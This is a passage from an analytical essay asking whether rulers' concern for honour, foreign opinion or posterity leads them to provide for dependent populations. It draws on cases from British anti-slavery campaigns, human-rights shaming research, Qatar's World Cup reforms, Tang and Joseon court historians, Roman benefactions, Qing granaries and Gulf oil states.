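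Britain did eventually act, banning its own slave trade in 1807 and spending the next sixty years trying to stop other countries'. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), at the peak more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that the whole effort cost Britain 1.8 per cent of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. By comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial strings averaged 0.23 per cent of their income from 1975 to 1996.

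Patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 per cent of national income a year. Most of the cost was trade that Britain gave up, and sugar also became more expensive. The separate items add up to 1.95 per cent, so the total may allow for some overlap, but the sacrifice was very large on either figure. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850.

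Kaufmann and Pape do not think Britain made these sacrifices to impress its peers. France and the United States resented British searches of their ships, and in 1841 there was a war scare with the United States. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They believed that God punished nations for their sins, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church, which discriminated against them, as parts of the same corruption. For them, ending slavery overseas was part of saving England.

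Dissenters also made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after the electoral reform of 1832, and the gap between the two main parties was usually much smaller, so even politicians who cared little about slaves needed Dissenters' votes. Even in 1807, conservatives in Parliament had wanted to seem responsive to the public, and abolition threatened them less than extending the vote would have. Their desire for legitimacy helped people overseas, but it was instrumental and directed at the British public.

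International prestige played a smaller part. By 1850 some leaders thought Britain would lose prestige if it abandoned the campaign, and this argument helped defeat a proposal in Parliament to withdraw the African squadron. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that other countries' resistance may have made Britain more determined to set an example.

Appiah could reply that his idea of honour includes self-respect and standing among one's fellow citizens, which fits the Dissenters' campaign fairly well. But on that reading, the case gives little support to the hope that foreign rulers' opinion will restrain a government. The audiences that mattered most were God and the voters who believed in him, and neither would restrain a ruler who had no faith and held no elections.

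Shame also did little to make other countries follow Britain. Denmark decided in 1792 to abolish its slave trade, partly because its government expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then press smaller nations to follow, but the trade mattered little to Denmark's economy. Brazil agreed to a ban in 1826 but enforced it only after British warships entered its harbours in 1850. British pressure caused so much resentment in France that abolitionists there had to distance themselves from their British allies. France freed its slaves in 1848, after a revolution at home.

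### Naming and shaming since the 1970s

Human rights groups now use Morel's method against governments worldwide, and political scientists call it naming and shaming. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to see what happened after governments were publicly criticised. She used three sources of criticism: Amnesty International, the news magazines *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and the United Nations Commission on Human Rights. She looked at abuses a year later, allowing for how repressive each country already was and for factors such as wealth and war. The table multiplies her estimates by three to show the difference between a government that all three sources criticised and one that none did.

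| Abuse a year later | Scale (higher is worse) | Estimated difference | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 0 to 2 | +0.14 | No |
| Disappearances | 0 to 2 | +0.09 | No |
| Political terror overall | 0 to 8 | +0.17 | Quite possibly |
| Violations of political rights | 0 to 6 | −0.06 | Quite possibly |
| The same, adjusted for which countries attract criticism | 0 to 6 | −0.37 | Borderline |

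Hafner-Burton concludes that governments often improve political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but continue or increase their use of terror. The evidence that political rights improve is rather weak after one year but clearer after three. Critics may also speak up just when a government is becoming more violent, in which case torture might have risen anyway, or risen further without the criticism.

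She offers two explanations for the pattern. Some leaders want to improve but find it easier to pass a law than to control the police. Others make a visible concession and use violence to cancel its effect. General Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, seems to have done the latter. Foreign criticism evidently bothered him, but his response was mostly for show. After his government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists in 1995, he answered the outcry abroad with a book, a video and supposedly spontaneous rallies. He also held local elections while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting.

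In OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, Amanda Murdie and David Davis summarise research that reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied about 130 countries from 1992 to 2004, using news reports on the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations. Criticism from these groups reduced abuses such as torture and killing only when the country also had many local rights groups or, more importantly, when foreign governments, international bodies or prominent individuals joined in. Pressure from abroad seemed to work even where local groups could not operate, which is encouraging for people whose ruler has crushed all opposition.

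Murdie and Davis think that governments were protecting their reputations, but the governments may also have been protecting their trade and territory. *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions* (Murdie and Peksen, 2013) found that the activities of human rights groups made sanctions against repressive governments more likely. A second paper, *The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions* (2014), found that the groups' criticism also made military intervention more likely. A government that gives way to critics who can persuade others to stop trading with it, or to invade it, may not care at all what those critics think. A ruler with a self-sufficient economy and unbeatable defences would face only disapproval, and these studies cannot show how much disapproval achieves by itself.

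The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Aloisi (2024) reviews *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, in which the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that governments listen to their friends and defy their enemies, but that friends prefer to keep quiet to avoid damaging a useful relationship. When the United States criticised Saudi Arabia over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi government released some dissidents. Terman thinks it would have reformed further if Washington had kept up the pressure. Iran dismissed Western criticism of a stoning sentence as propaganda and replied that the United States executed people too. Terman writes in *Public Seminar* that shaming is therefore most common where it is least likely to work.

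The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records, provides some evidence for this. In more than 40,000 recommendations from its first two rounds, governments went easier on their strategic partners. But when they did criticise their partners, the partners accepted their recommendations more often than very similar ones from other countries. Accepting a recommendation is easy, and does not show that a government followed it. Alliances may not fully explain why some governments stay silent. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming*, argues that principles and domestic politics also affect which governments speak out.

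Foreign criticism can even make things worse for the people it is meant to help. In 2002 a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery. Campaigners abroad circulated incorrect information about her case, opponents accused Nigerian activists of helping foreigners to insult their country, and the activists asked for the international campaign to stop. A ruler facing foreign criticism can also win esteem from one audience by defying another. In Uganda, President Museveni made a public show of signing a law against homosexuality to demonstrate that foreigners could not tell Uganda what to do.

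In *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations*, Steinert and Smidt (2025) found that rulers also take revenge on people who inform outsiders. When a local group complains to the United Nations' human rights experts, the experts may send the government a public letter that names the group. Governments that receive more letters could already be more repressive, so the study used the fact that newly appointed experts handle fewer complaints to estimate the letters' own effect. It estimates that each additional letter increases repression of civil society groups by 6.5 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much repression typically varies. However, the number of new experts in a year is the same for every country, so other worldwide changes could have distorted this estimate.

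Steinert and Smidt also surveyed 66 of the groups named in such letters, in 15 countries. Several said their government had become somewhat more repressive towards civil society after they complained, and none said it had become less repressive. Other researchers have found that complaints to the United Nations are associated with better treatment of the population as a whole, so the people who complain may suffer for an improvement that mostly benefits others. A ruler with automated surveillance could identify the source of every leak, so few people might be willing to complain.

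### Qatar and the World Cup

Qatar's preparations for the 2022 football World Cup are a modern case in which a government's wish for international prestige helped people with little power. When FIFA chose Qatar as host in 2010, migrants made up more than 90 per cent of the country's workforce. They could not vote or form unions, and did not receive the generous welfare that citizens did. Under the kafala sponsorship system, they also needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. Like Beetham's early factory workers, they were easy to replace individually, though essential as a group.

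Journalists and human rights groups soon reported unpaid wages and unexplained deaths. In 2014 trade unionists filed a complaint against Qatar at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO closed the case in 2017 after Qatar agreed to a programme of reforms. Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers in 2018 and for domestic workers in 2020. In 2020 it passed laws letting workers change jobs without their employer's consent and setting a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275. The next year it tightened its ban on outdoor work in the summer heat. The ILO reported that clinics run by the Qatar Red Crescent treated 351 patients for heat-related illness in the summer of 2022, down from 1,520 two years earlier.

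These reforms improved people's lives, so they count as provision even if Qatar made them for its image. But Qatar had other reasons for wanting approval. Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states had cut off trade and travel with Qatar in June 2017, a few months before the agreement with the ILO, and Qatar needed support in the West. It may also have feared losing the right to host the tournament.

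After the final in December 2022, the world's attention moved on. The main reforms remained law, but Amnesty International reported in late 2023 that progress had largely stalled. Employers still obstructed people who tried to change jobs, and workers struggled to recover unpaid wages. The authorities had not properly investigated many workers' deaths, so many families never learned the cause and had little chance of compensation. In 2024 a report that FIFA had commissioned concluded that FIFA had a responsibility to help compensate workers. FIFA instead set up a $50 million fund for other good causes, and in December it awarded the 2034 World Cup to Saudi Arabia, the only bidder. A government considering similar reforms could reasonably conclude that football's authorities do not care very much whether it protects workers.

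### One ruler, or a few

Leopold, Abacha and the Qatari government all faced outsiders who did not depend on them, found out what they were doing and disapproved of it. A single ruler of the whole world would face no such outsiders, because everyone who could judge her would be her subject. She would be in Hiero's position. People in one region might learn that she was starving another and think badly of her, but saying so would be risky.

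If a few rulers divided the world between them, each would have equals whose respect she could not compel. Hegel's argument suggests that she might therefore care a great deal about their opinion. This would help dependent populations only if the other rulers thought that neglecting such people was shameful. If they all neglected their subjects, none would lose standing with the rest, and any ruler who objected would invite questions about how she treated her own. The leading Atlantic powers were in much this position in the 1780s, when they all profited from slavery. Britain turned against it because of a religious movement among its own citizens, who could petition Parliament and later vote. Rulers who did not need their citizens could ignore such a movement.

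Vanity might still lead one ruler to treat her subjects better than other rulers treat theirs. If she won admiration for how healthy and well educated they were, the others might feel they had to keep up, as in the contest between cities that Simonides proposed. But one ruler would have to go first, and the others would have to admire her for it instead of thinking her soft. A small group of rulers could just as easily agree not to discuss how their subjects live.

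Such rulers could probably use satellites and spies to learn far more about one another's territories than Casement learned by steamboat. But they might have little reason to share what they learned, and a ruler they exposed could claim that the pictures were AI fakes. Her rivals would be the most eager to expose her, but she would find their criticism the easiest to dismiss. She might listen to her friends, but they would have the most to lose by speaking.

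## Reputation after death

A ruler can frighten or bribe the living, but not people who have yet to be born. If she wants future generations to think well of her, she has a reason to behave decently even after her living critics have stopped speaking out. Future generations can't help or harm her, so she wants their esteem almost purely for its own sake, unless she worries that a bad name will hurt her heirs. China and Korea both set up government offices that tried to make use of this desire for esteem.

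### Court historians in China

By the Later Han dynasty (25–220), scribes attended the Chinese emperor's audiences and kept court diaries of what he said and did. *Le Bureau de l'histoire en Chine sous la dynastie des Tang (618-907)* (Chaussende, 2012) describes how the Tang emperors turned this practice into a system. Historians in an office inside the palace used the diaries to write annals of each reign, called veritable records, and used those to write a history of the dynasty. Their instructions forbade them to give undeserved praise or hide wrongdoing. According to Taiwan Review's *Historians of Sung* (1969), the diaries also reminded the emperor that posterity would judge him. Custom barred him from reading them.

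Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649, did more than any other emperor to break this custom. He came to power by having two of his brothers killed, one of them the crown prince, and then forcing his father to give up the throne. According to The World of Chinese, he first asked to see the diaries in 635, and the historians refused. Chaussende translates an account of another attempt in 640, when Taizong told his minister Fang Xuanling that he wanted to learn from his mistakes. Fang explained that historians recorded a ruler's good and bad deeds in the hope that he would not break the law, but then prepared an abridged set of annals and handed it over.

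Taizong found that the historians had described the killings in veiled language. He told them to cut the embellishments and write plainly, saying he had acted to bring stability to the state and benefit the people. He compared himself to the Duke of Zhou, a model of virtue who had executed two rebellious brothers of his own. Taizong could claim to be defending honest history while telling the historians how to justify him. He may also have been thinking of his own safety. Chaussende notes that opponents could have used the killings to undermine his legitimacy.

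Two years later, according to an eleventh-century history that Taiwan Review quotes, Taizong asked the diarist Chu Suiliang for his notes and was refused again. Taizong then asked whether Chu would record it if the emperor did something bad, and Chu said he would not dare leave it out. Another official added that even if Chu left it out, everyone else in the empire would record it, and Taizong agreed.

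In 839 a later emperor, Wenzong, began reading the diarist Wei Mo's notes. Wei Mo objected that if emperors read the notes, historians would have to distort them, and later generations would have no reason to believe them. Wenzong stopped, though he admitted that he had read the diaries once before. Wei Mo's argument is much like Hiero's complaint about forced praise, and it implies that people will believe praise of an emperor only if historians were free to criticize him.

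The system had many gaps. *The Record of Administrative Affairs*, a chapter on Tang historical writing, notes that Taizong made many crucial decisions in private meetings with no diarist present. The official histories also give no sign that anyone formally recorded the emperor's life in his private quarters, where he spent most of his time, according to *The Inner Palace Diary (Nei Ch'i-chü chu)* (2009). The historian Liu Zhiji (661–721) complained in a resignation letter that his colleagues gossiped so much that the whole court knew of a critical phrase before the writer had put down his brush. One supervisor told him to write plainly and another to conceal evil. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), officials began submitting the diaries to the emperor, and the diaries lost much of their value as evidence.

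### The Joseon annals

The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392, guarded its records more strictly. The king did not conduct official business without a historian present, and only historians could read the daily notes they took. After a king died, a special office used the notes to compile the annals of his reign. Officials then washed the ink off the drafts. They came to keep copies of the annals in four places, and the Japanese invasions of 1592–98 destroyed all but one set. The National Library of Korea's *Documents of the Joseon Royal Family* puts the surviving annals at 888 books.

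The annals record that in 1404 King Taejong fell off his horse while hunting deer and told his attendants not to let the historian know.

*The Idea of "Upright Writing" in Joseon Historiography* (Song 2022) traces how kings and officials fought over the historians' authority. Taejo, the first Joseon king, read the historians' notes in 1398 over his secretary's objections. The ban on reading them grew firmer under his successors, and by 1477 King Seongjong himself said it would be wrong for a king to read them. Officials used the annals as a threat. In 1399 they told the king that a ruler should fear two things, Heaven and the historian's brush. When King Myeongjong wanted Buddhist facilities in the palace in 1551, they warned him that he could ignore his living critics but could not take back a judgement in the annals.

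The threat did not always work. In 1480 Seongjong jailed more than 400 students who had petitioned against Buddhism. When his chief secretary asked how this would look in the histories, Seongjong replied that historians should just record the facts, and that he didn't care whether they wrote it down. When other officials warned that posterity would condemn him, he answered that posterity would form its own opinion. Jihye Song reads this as an attempt to deny historians the right to pass moral judgement. The episode also shows that a king could respect the ban on reading the historians' notes without much fear of what was in them.

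His son Yeonsangun cared much more, and in 1498 he had the historian Kim Ilson executed over passages Kim had written in a draft history. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2017) explain in *An Annotated Translation of Daily Records of King Yeonsangun, Chapter One* that he persecuted historians because he thought they condemned his policies and his private life. Much of the source material for his reign disappeared as a result. Officials deposed him in 1506, and historians under his successor called the account of his reign "daily records", denying it the usual title of "veritable records".

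Modern historians suspect that those writers exaggerated his violence, and *A Study on the Tradition of the Image of Lord Yeonsan in the Archives* (2012) finds that later authors added fiction to his reputation as a tyrant. Factions that won power at court also revised the records of more respectable reigns, producing second versions of the annals of three later kings. When an official suggested in 1727 that the court stop washing the drafts, King Yeongjo refused because the historians had seen and heard different things, and their disagreements would never end if the drafts survived. Washing protected historians from revenge, but it also destroyed the evidence readers needed to check the official account.

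Kings clearly cared what historians wrote about them, or Taizong would not have kept asking to see it and Taejong would not have tried to hide his fall. The evidence that this concern made them behave better is much weaker. Most of these stories come from historians and officials, who had every reason to present historians as powerful. The officials who warned kings about posterity also ran the government and could remove a king, as they did in 1506. A king who gave way to them may have feared the officials themselves rather than the judgment of posterity.

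People at the bottom of society could not count on the historians. In the disputes of 1480 and 1551, officials invoked posterity on behalf of Confucian students and against Buddhism. Korea had many slaves, and the class that supplied the historians owned many of them, so a king who wanted a good name in the annals had to satisfy slaveholders.

### Rulers who wrote their own record

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, left an account of his achievements, the *Res Gestae*, to go on bronze tablets outside his tomb. In it he boasts of repairing temples, conquering peoples and making gifts of money that each reached at least 250,000 people. He does not mention the purge of 43 BC, in which he and two allies had hundreds of their opponents killed.

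The gifts did provide for the people of Rome to some extent, though Augustus also had reason to keep them happy because they could riot. He also boasts that he captured about 30,000 runaway slaves who had taken up arms and returned them to their masters for punishment. He evidently expected posterity to admire this. A ruler can only guess what later generations will value, and he will probably guess that they will share the values of the people around him. An improvement in moral standards after his death can help his subjects only if he anticipates it.

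Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BC, is a more hopeful case. He had his edicts carved on rocks and pillars across his empire. In one, he reports that his conquest of Kalinga, on the east coast, killed 100,000 people, that he deported another 150,000, and that many more died. He says he deeply regrets it. Other edicts describe wells, shade trees planted along the roads, and medical care for people and animals. He asked his descendants not to seek new conquests, and to be merciful if they made any.

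But Ashoka kept Kalinga. In his edict of remorse he does not offer to send the deported people home, and he warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them, however sorry he is. He also kept the death penalty, though he allowed condemned prisoners three days' grace. At the two known sites in Kalinga, his masons left out the edict of remorse and carved other edicts with instructions for officials to treat the inhabitants fairly. Those instructions may have done the Kalingans more good than an apology, if the officials obeyed them. Most of what we know of his good works comes from Ashoka himself.

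Ashoka claimed to care little for fame unless it led people to live rightly, and said he made his efforts for the sake of the next world. If he meant this, his reputation after death was only part of his motive.

### A god as the audience

For a dependent population, a god who sees everything would be an ideal audience for the ruler's conduct. The ruler could not fool such a god with a sham hospital or destroy the evidence, so if the god cared how her subjects lived, and she believed that it did, she would have to provide for them. The Korean officials' Heaven was vaguer. The official who in 1399 told the king to fear it explained that he meant moral principle, not the blue sky.

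In practice, a believer has to learn from other people what God wants. In 390, soldiers of the Roman emperor Theodosius massacred thousands of people in Thessalonica after a mob killed one of his commanders. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, refused to give Theodosius communion until he repented, and the emperor did penance in public. Two years earlier, Theodosius had ordered a bishop to rebuild a synagogue that a Christian mob had burned down, but he withdrew the order after Ambrose told him it would offend God. Following Ambrose's view of what God wanted, Theodosius did penance for the massacre but abandoned the Jews whose synagogue had been burned.

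Ambrose also had a following and an office that Theodosius could not easily take from him. A ruler with no such limits could appoint priests who found her blameless, or decide for herself what God wanted. If she expected God to forgive her, she might put off treating people decently until she was dying. Still, sincere faith is one of the few motives that can last when no human critics are left, and a ruler who feared hell would have reason to be careful even with subjects nobody else would ever hear about.

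### Historians from other galaxies

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten gives posterity a much larger role. He supposes that humanity will spread to millions of galaxies and still remember its time on Earth as special. Historians of Earth would then vastly outnumber the people they studied. Colony ships could carry a copy of the whole internet as it was in 2026, so these historians could write biographies of almost everyone alive now, not only kings and generals.

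Alexander's example is St Veronica, who according to tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. She has a feast day, churches and many paintings, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander wants well-off people in Silicon Valley to stop worrying about their share of the future and do something worth remembering.

This could restrain rulers, though he does not offer it for that purpose. Historians with that much material could read what a ruler's subjects wrote about her and find out who had lived in comfort while others went without. Small kindnesses would be worth more than they are today, and a ruler who had provided for billions of people might expect more gratitude than Veronica received for offering a cloth.

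Alexander notes that Pontius Pilate is also still remembered, as is a Mesopotamian merchant known for selling terrible copper. A ruler who wanted above all to be remembered could therefore achieve it by doing something monstrous. A larger audience is also unlikely to matter much to anyone's conscience, since people who are unmoved by the thought of a million future readers may be equally unmoved by a trillion.

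### What posterity admires, and who keeps the files

Taizong's later reputation would encourage an ambitious usurper. David McMullen, a historian of Tang China, notes that tradition ranks him above almost all the other 558 emperors and credits him with an open, principled and benign idea of how to rule. New World Encyclopedia's *Emperor Taizong of Tang* describes his reign as the standard by which people measured later emperors. Perhaps he governed well partly to make up for the way he took the throne, in which case his subjects benefited from his concern for his reputation. But his fame also rests on conquest, including his destruction of the Eastern Turks' power in 630.

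Later generations also live with what a conqueror built but never meet the people he killed. A ruler who neglected a dependent population to settle the galaxy could expect the settlers' descendants to be grateful to her. They might regret the neglect, as people now regret that labourers died building famous monuments, without thinking much less of her.

She might also control everything they knew. The official who told Taizong that the whole empire would record his misdeeds assumed that people had writing materials and some privacy. A ruler with automated surveillance could find their diaries, and AI could rewrite an archive far more thoroughly than Taizong's historians rewrote theirs. Alexander's colony ships would preserve the truth only if she let them carry it. Copies beyond her reach would help, but the Korean repositories all belonged to the government.

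As Wei Mo points out, nobody trusts a record the ruler can tamper with, so she has one reason to leave the archive alone. She might even let independent people keep records she could not alter, although she would have to decide this before she had much to hide.

### A ruler who does not die

All these arrangements assumed that the ruler would die. The Joseon office that compiled a king's annals, for example, opened only after his death. If medicine allowed a ruler to live indefinitely, there might never be a generation free to judge her. Each new generation would grow up under her rule, with the same reasons to flatter her as the last.

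An undying ruler, however, would hear what later historians said about her, whereas Augustus was dead when they called him a hypocrite. She would also have to keep her secrets for much longer. A secret with a 1 per cent chance of coming out each year has a 63 per cent chance of coming out within a century and a better than 99 per cent chance within five centuries. A ruler who thought that far ahead and cared what people would say might find it easier to build the real hospital. But she could also keep correcting historians, which Taizong could not do once he died.

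## What honour-seeking rulers gave to people they did not need

Some rulers and rich elites have had little need for particular groups of people. What they gave those groups partly shows what a desire for honour achieves when need is weak.

### Gifts to Greek and Roman cities

In Greek cities, and later across the Roman Empire, rich citizens paid for temples, baths, festivals and public dinners, and their cities thanked them with statues and inscriptions. The French historian Paul Veyne made this custom a subject of study in its own right in 1976. He called it euergetism, from the Greek word for a benefactor. According to Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek's *Benefactors and the Polis, a Long-Term Perspective*, Veyne thought notables gave to express their superiority and found a particular satisfaction in doing so. He did not believe they gained any clear economic, social or political advantage.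 If he was right, powerful people gave for centuries from something close to an intrinsic motive.

Zuiderhoek (2009), in *Giving for a return*, accepts much of Veyne's account but not the claim that the gifts were disinterested. His evidence is a collection of about 500 gifts from Roman Asia Minor, now part of Turkey. In the first and second centuries AD, a few families there were gaining most of the wealth and power, and relations with poorer citizens were becoming tense. According to Kuhn's review, *Arjan Zuiderhoek, The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire*, Zuiderhoek sees the gifts as a way to avoid conflict. A notable who paid for a bathhouse showed poorer citizens that their citizenship still mattered, and by cheering him they accepted his right to lead. He uses Beetham's theory of legitimacy to make this case.

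He shows that benefactors received honours and that the honours were useful to them, but not that they would have stopped giving if the honours had been useless. A benefactor could enjoy his statue and also profit from it, and after two thousand years we can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Zuiderhoek (2006), in *Citizens, elites and benefactors*, points out that the notables lived mainly off land that tenants and slaves worked for them. Ordinary townspeople knew them as magistrates, customers and benefactors, and seldom as exploiters. The notables therefore funded their gifts to townspeople, whose labour they hardly needed, with wealth they took from the tenants and slaves whose labour they depended on.

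The benefactors were not very generous. Zuiderhoek based his estimate on some of the most expensive gifts on record, and still found that they spent only a few per cent of the elite's yearly income (about 3 to 5 per cent, according to Masunaga's 2012 review of his book). Most gifts towards buildings covered only part of the work, such as a repair or a few columns for a temple. Zuiderhoek thinks the cities could have paid for their normal services without any benefactors, and that the gifts did little to raise most people's standard of living. Masunaga objects that Zuiderhoek bases his calculations on an average city and doesn't name a real one that matches it, so the percentages are rough.

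The historian Hendrik Bolkestein contrasted Greek and Roman benefactors, who gave to the citizen community, with donors in ancient Egypt and Palestine, who gave alms to the poor as such. Arthur Hands replied that poorer citizens still benefited from cheap food, schooling and baths. Both can be right, but poor people who were not citizens could expect less.

In *Communal dining in the Roman West*, Wen (2018) studied who was invited when rich people paid for public meals in Italy and the western provinces. In about 77 per cent of cases the food went to the male citizens, the town councillors or both. Women make up 5 per cent of the groups that the inscriptions mention, though some may have eaten as part of "the people". When women were invited, they usually got the same food as men. Donors who handed out cash tended to give more to people of higher rank, the opposite of what a donor trying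 to relieve poverty would have done. At one dinner, each councillor received 8 sesterces, each member of the next rank 6, each ordinary citizen 4 and each woman 2.

Even a large gift might buy each citizen only one dinner a year. One donor left the town of Spoletium 1.5 million sesterces, which would have earned about 75,000 a year. That was enough to give between 4,700 and 9,400 citizens a dinner with cakes and sweet wine, at 8 to 16 sesterces a head.

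Wen's most encouraging finding for a dependent population is that benefactors kept feeding citizens whose votes no longer mattered. Town councils gradually took over the choice of magistrates and reduced popular elections to a formality, yet ordinary citizens remained the most common guests. Wen suggests that people still regarded the citizen body as the only source of political legitimacy. If so, the benefactors wanted approval from people who could no longer give them office. But those people could still riot, and many historians think popular assemblies in the Greek east kept some real influence well into the third century.

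Recorded gifts in Asia Minor fell sharply from about AD 220. Zuiderhoek suggests that the imperial government was taking more control, so local notables had less reason to keep the peace in their own cities. This is some evidence against Veyne's view that notables gave for the pleasure of giving, since they should then have carried on. But the empire was also in crisis, and some notables may no longer have been able to afford to give.

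### The emperors' grain and money

Emperors gave on a larger scale. Under Augustus, about 200,000 male citizens in Rome each received enough free grain every month to feed two people but not three. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City* estimates that recipients and their families numbered 520,000, in a city of between 790,000 and 1.09 million. The scheme excluded slaves and many recent migrants and other poor residents. Egyptian farmers supplied much of the grain as tax.

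In *The Life of Augustus*, Suetonius quotes Augustus as saying that he had wanted to abolish the dole because Italians were neglecting their farms, but had decided against it because someone would bring it back "through desire for popular favour". Augustus was thinking of what a future politician might do to win over the crowd. A ruler with no possible rivals would not have to worry about that, and could end the dole whenever she wanted.

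Suetonius also records that during a severe food shortage Augustus expelled foreigners other than doctors and teachers from the city, along with gladiators, slaves for sale and some household slaves. This left more food for the citizens, whose goodwill he wanted. His successor Tiberius told the Senate that neglecting the grain supply would ruin the state, which suggests that emperors feared hungry citizens as well as wanting their approval.

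The alimenta, a scheme that Nerva probably founded and Trajan expanded around AD 100, looks more like charity. The treasury lent money to Italian landowners, and their interest payments supported local children. A bronze tablet from Veleia, in northern Italy, sets out the terms of Trajan's main scheme there. The scheme supported 245 legitimate boys at 16 sesterces a month each, but only 34 legitimate girls, at 12 sesterces, and two illegitimate children at lower rates. A legitimate boy received 192 sesterces a year, many times the price of a dinner at Spoletium.

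The children's need cannot explain why the scheme supported seven times as many boys as girls. The senator Pliny praised Trajan for raising children who would grow up to serve in the army, and a ruler with automated soldiers would not need them for that. Trajan also advertised the scheme on his coins. It covered only Italy, but he funded it partly with plunder from his conquest of Dacia, roughly modern Romania, so the people he had conquered helped pay for his reputation as a father to Italian children.

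### The Qing granaries

Qing China (1644–1912) did much more for the very poor. Confucian teaching held that a ruler had a duty to feed the people, and that disasters might show he was losing Heaven's approval. The Qing emperors were Manchus who had conquered China, so they had a particular reason to prove themselves proper Confucian rulers.

China's Qing rulers kept large stores of grain in almost every county. Officials sold some of it cheaply in spring, when food was scarce, and bought more after the harvest. They could also lend it or give it away. *Nourish the People* (1991), by Pierre-Étienne Will and R. Bin Wong, is the standard history of this system. In 1748 the Qianlong emperor cut the target for the main state granaries from about 48 million shi (a shi is roughly 100 litres) to about 34 million, partly because he feared that official purchases were driving up prices. Late in the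 century, reported stocks, including those in local community granaries, reached about 45 million shi.

China then had about 300 million people, so this came to some 15 litres each. At the usual adult famine ration of about half a litre a day, the granaries held enough to feed everyone for about a month. Since harvests seldom failed everywhere at once, officials could keep people in a stricken region alive for much longer.

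Qing officials did so in 1743 and 1744, after a drought in Zhili, the province around Beijing. They visited villages, listed households by how poor they were and gave out grain and money accordingly. Children received half rations, and families who had enough to live on received nothing. The historian Mike Davis, drawing on an earlier study by Will, writes that the government supported about two million people for eight months and brought in most of the grain from outside the drought area. Nothing in the Roman record compares with this relief effort, and a Roman benefactor would have chosen recipients by citizenship rather than need.

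Emperors also had practical reasons to prevent famine. The land tax supplied about three quarters of the government's revenue in the middle of the century, and peasants who starved to death could not pay it. Hungry peasants might also rebel, which was especially worrying near the capital. Some frontier provinces held unusually large stocks per head because their granaries also fed armies. Will and Wong's history is therefore strong evidence that rulers took the duty to feed people seriously, but weaker evidence that they would have fed people they did not need.

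Officials could also exploit the emperor's wish to be benevolent. In 1781 Qianlong discovered that officials in Gansu province had been inventing droughts for years and pocketing the relief money. He had dozens of them executed. Until then, he could believe he was saving people from starvation, when they were not starving and the granaries that should have protected them were short of grain.

The granary system declined after the 1790s. The government used grain and money to fight a long rebellion, the population kept growing, and local officials found the granaries expensive and troublesome to maintain. The civil wars of the 1850s and 1860s emptied many of the remaining granaries. When drought struck northern China from 1876 to 1879, between 9 and 13 million people died. Officials still believed that a good government fed the hungry, and some worked hard to do it, but they no longer had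 the grain.

A ruler whose machines made her immensely rich could easily refill the granaries, but she might have other priorities. The Qing court had money for armies in the 1870s, and its ministers argued over whether defending the frontier should come before famine relief.

### Citizens and foreigners in oil states

Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their own citizens. Oil pays for the government, and foreigners do most of the work. Yet rulers treat citizens better than foreign workers, the opposite of what we would expect if they cared only for people who were economically useful, as the theory of the rentier state might suggest.

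Kuwait had about 5 million residents at the end of 2024, and fewer than 1.6 million were citizens. The state employs most citizens who have jobs, and it gives citizens free health care, free schooling and help with housing. Citizens of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who are only about a tenth of the population, receive similar benefits. A foreign worker there can bring his family only if he earns at least 4,000 dirhams a month (about $1,090), or 3,000 plus housing. That shuts out most labourers, so the country gets their work without having to educate their children. Qatar improved conditions for its migrants when the World Cup drew attention to them, but it still gave them far less than it gave citizens.

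In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb explains why most citizens of the richest oil states gain little from business growth and may see it as a threat to their share of the oil. Businesses in most countries employ citizens, but in these states citizens live on government salaries and businesses hire cheaper foreigners. Kuwait's elected parliament was strong enough to defend public salaries, often at the expense of business. The UAE had no such parliament, and its ruling families built up Dubai's ports, airline and property market with imported labour, although this made citizens a small minority in their own country.

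Herb's comparison shows that Emirati rulers overrode their citizens' wishes about the kind of country they lived in, but still paid them generously. This is one of the more hopeful facts for a dependent population, because the citizens received more than their labour was worth and had no vote that mattered. The rulers may have felt obliged to families they had known for generations, or wanted their respect.

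Gulf rulers also had reasons to fear their citizens. Citizens serve in the army and police, and the UAE has conscripted its young men since 2014. A government can deport discontented foreigners but not discontented citizens. In January 2011, three days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, the emir of Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic foods for more than a year. The official reason was a set of national anniversaries. Foreign residents, who outnumbered citizens by two to one, got nothing. The timing fits well with Eibl and Hertog's argument that Gulf welfare grew out of fear, although the anniversaries were real.

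Rulers who provide only for citizens can save money by taking citizenship away from some of them. The emir of Kuwait suspended parliament in May 2024, and the government then began to revoke citizenships on a large scale. By May 2025 the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost theirs, at least 26,000 of them women. Many had become Kuwaiti through marriage decades earlier. The government said it was correcting fraud and past mistakes. It promised that these women would keep some benefits, which now depended on that promise.

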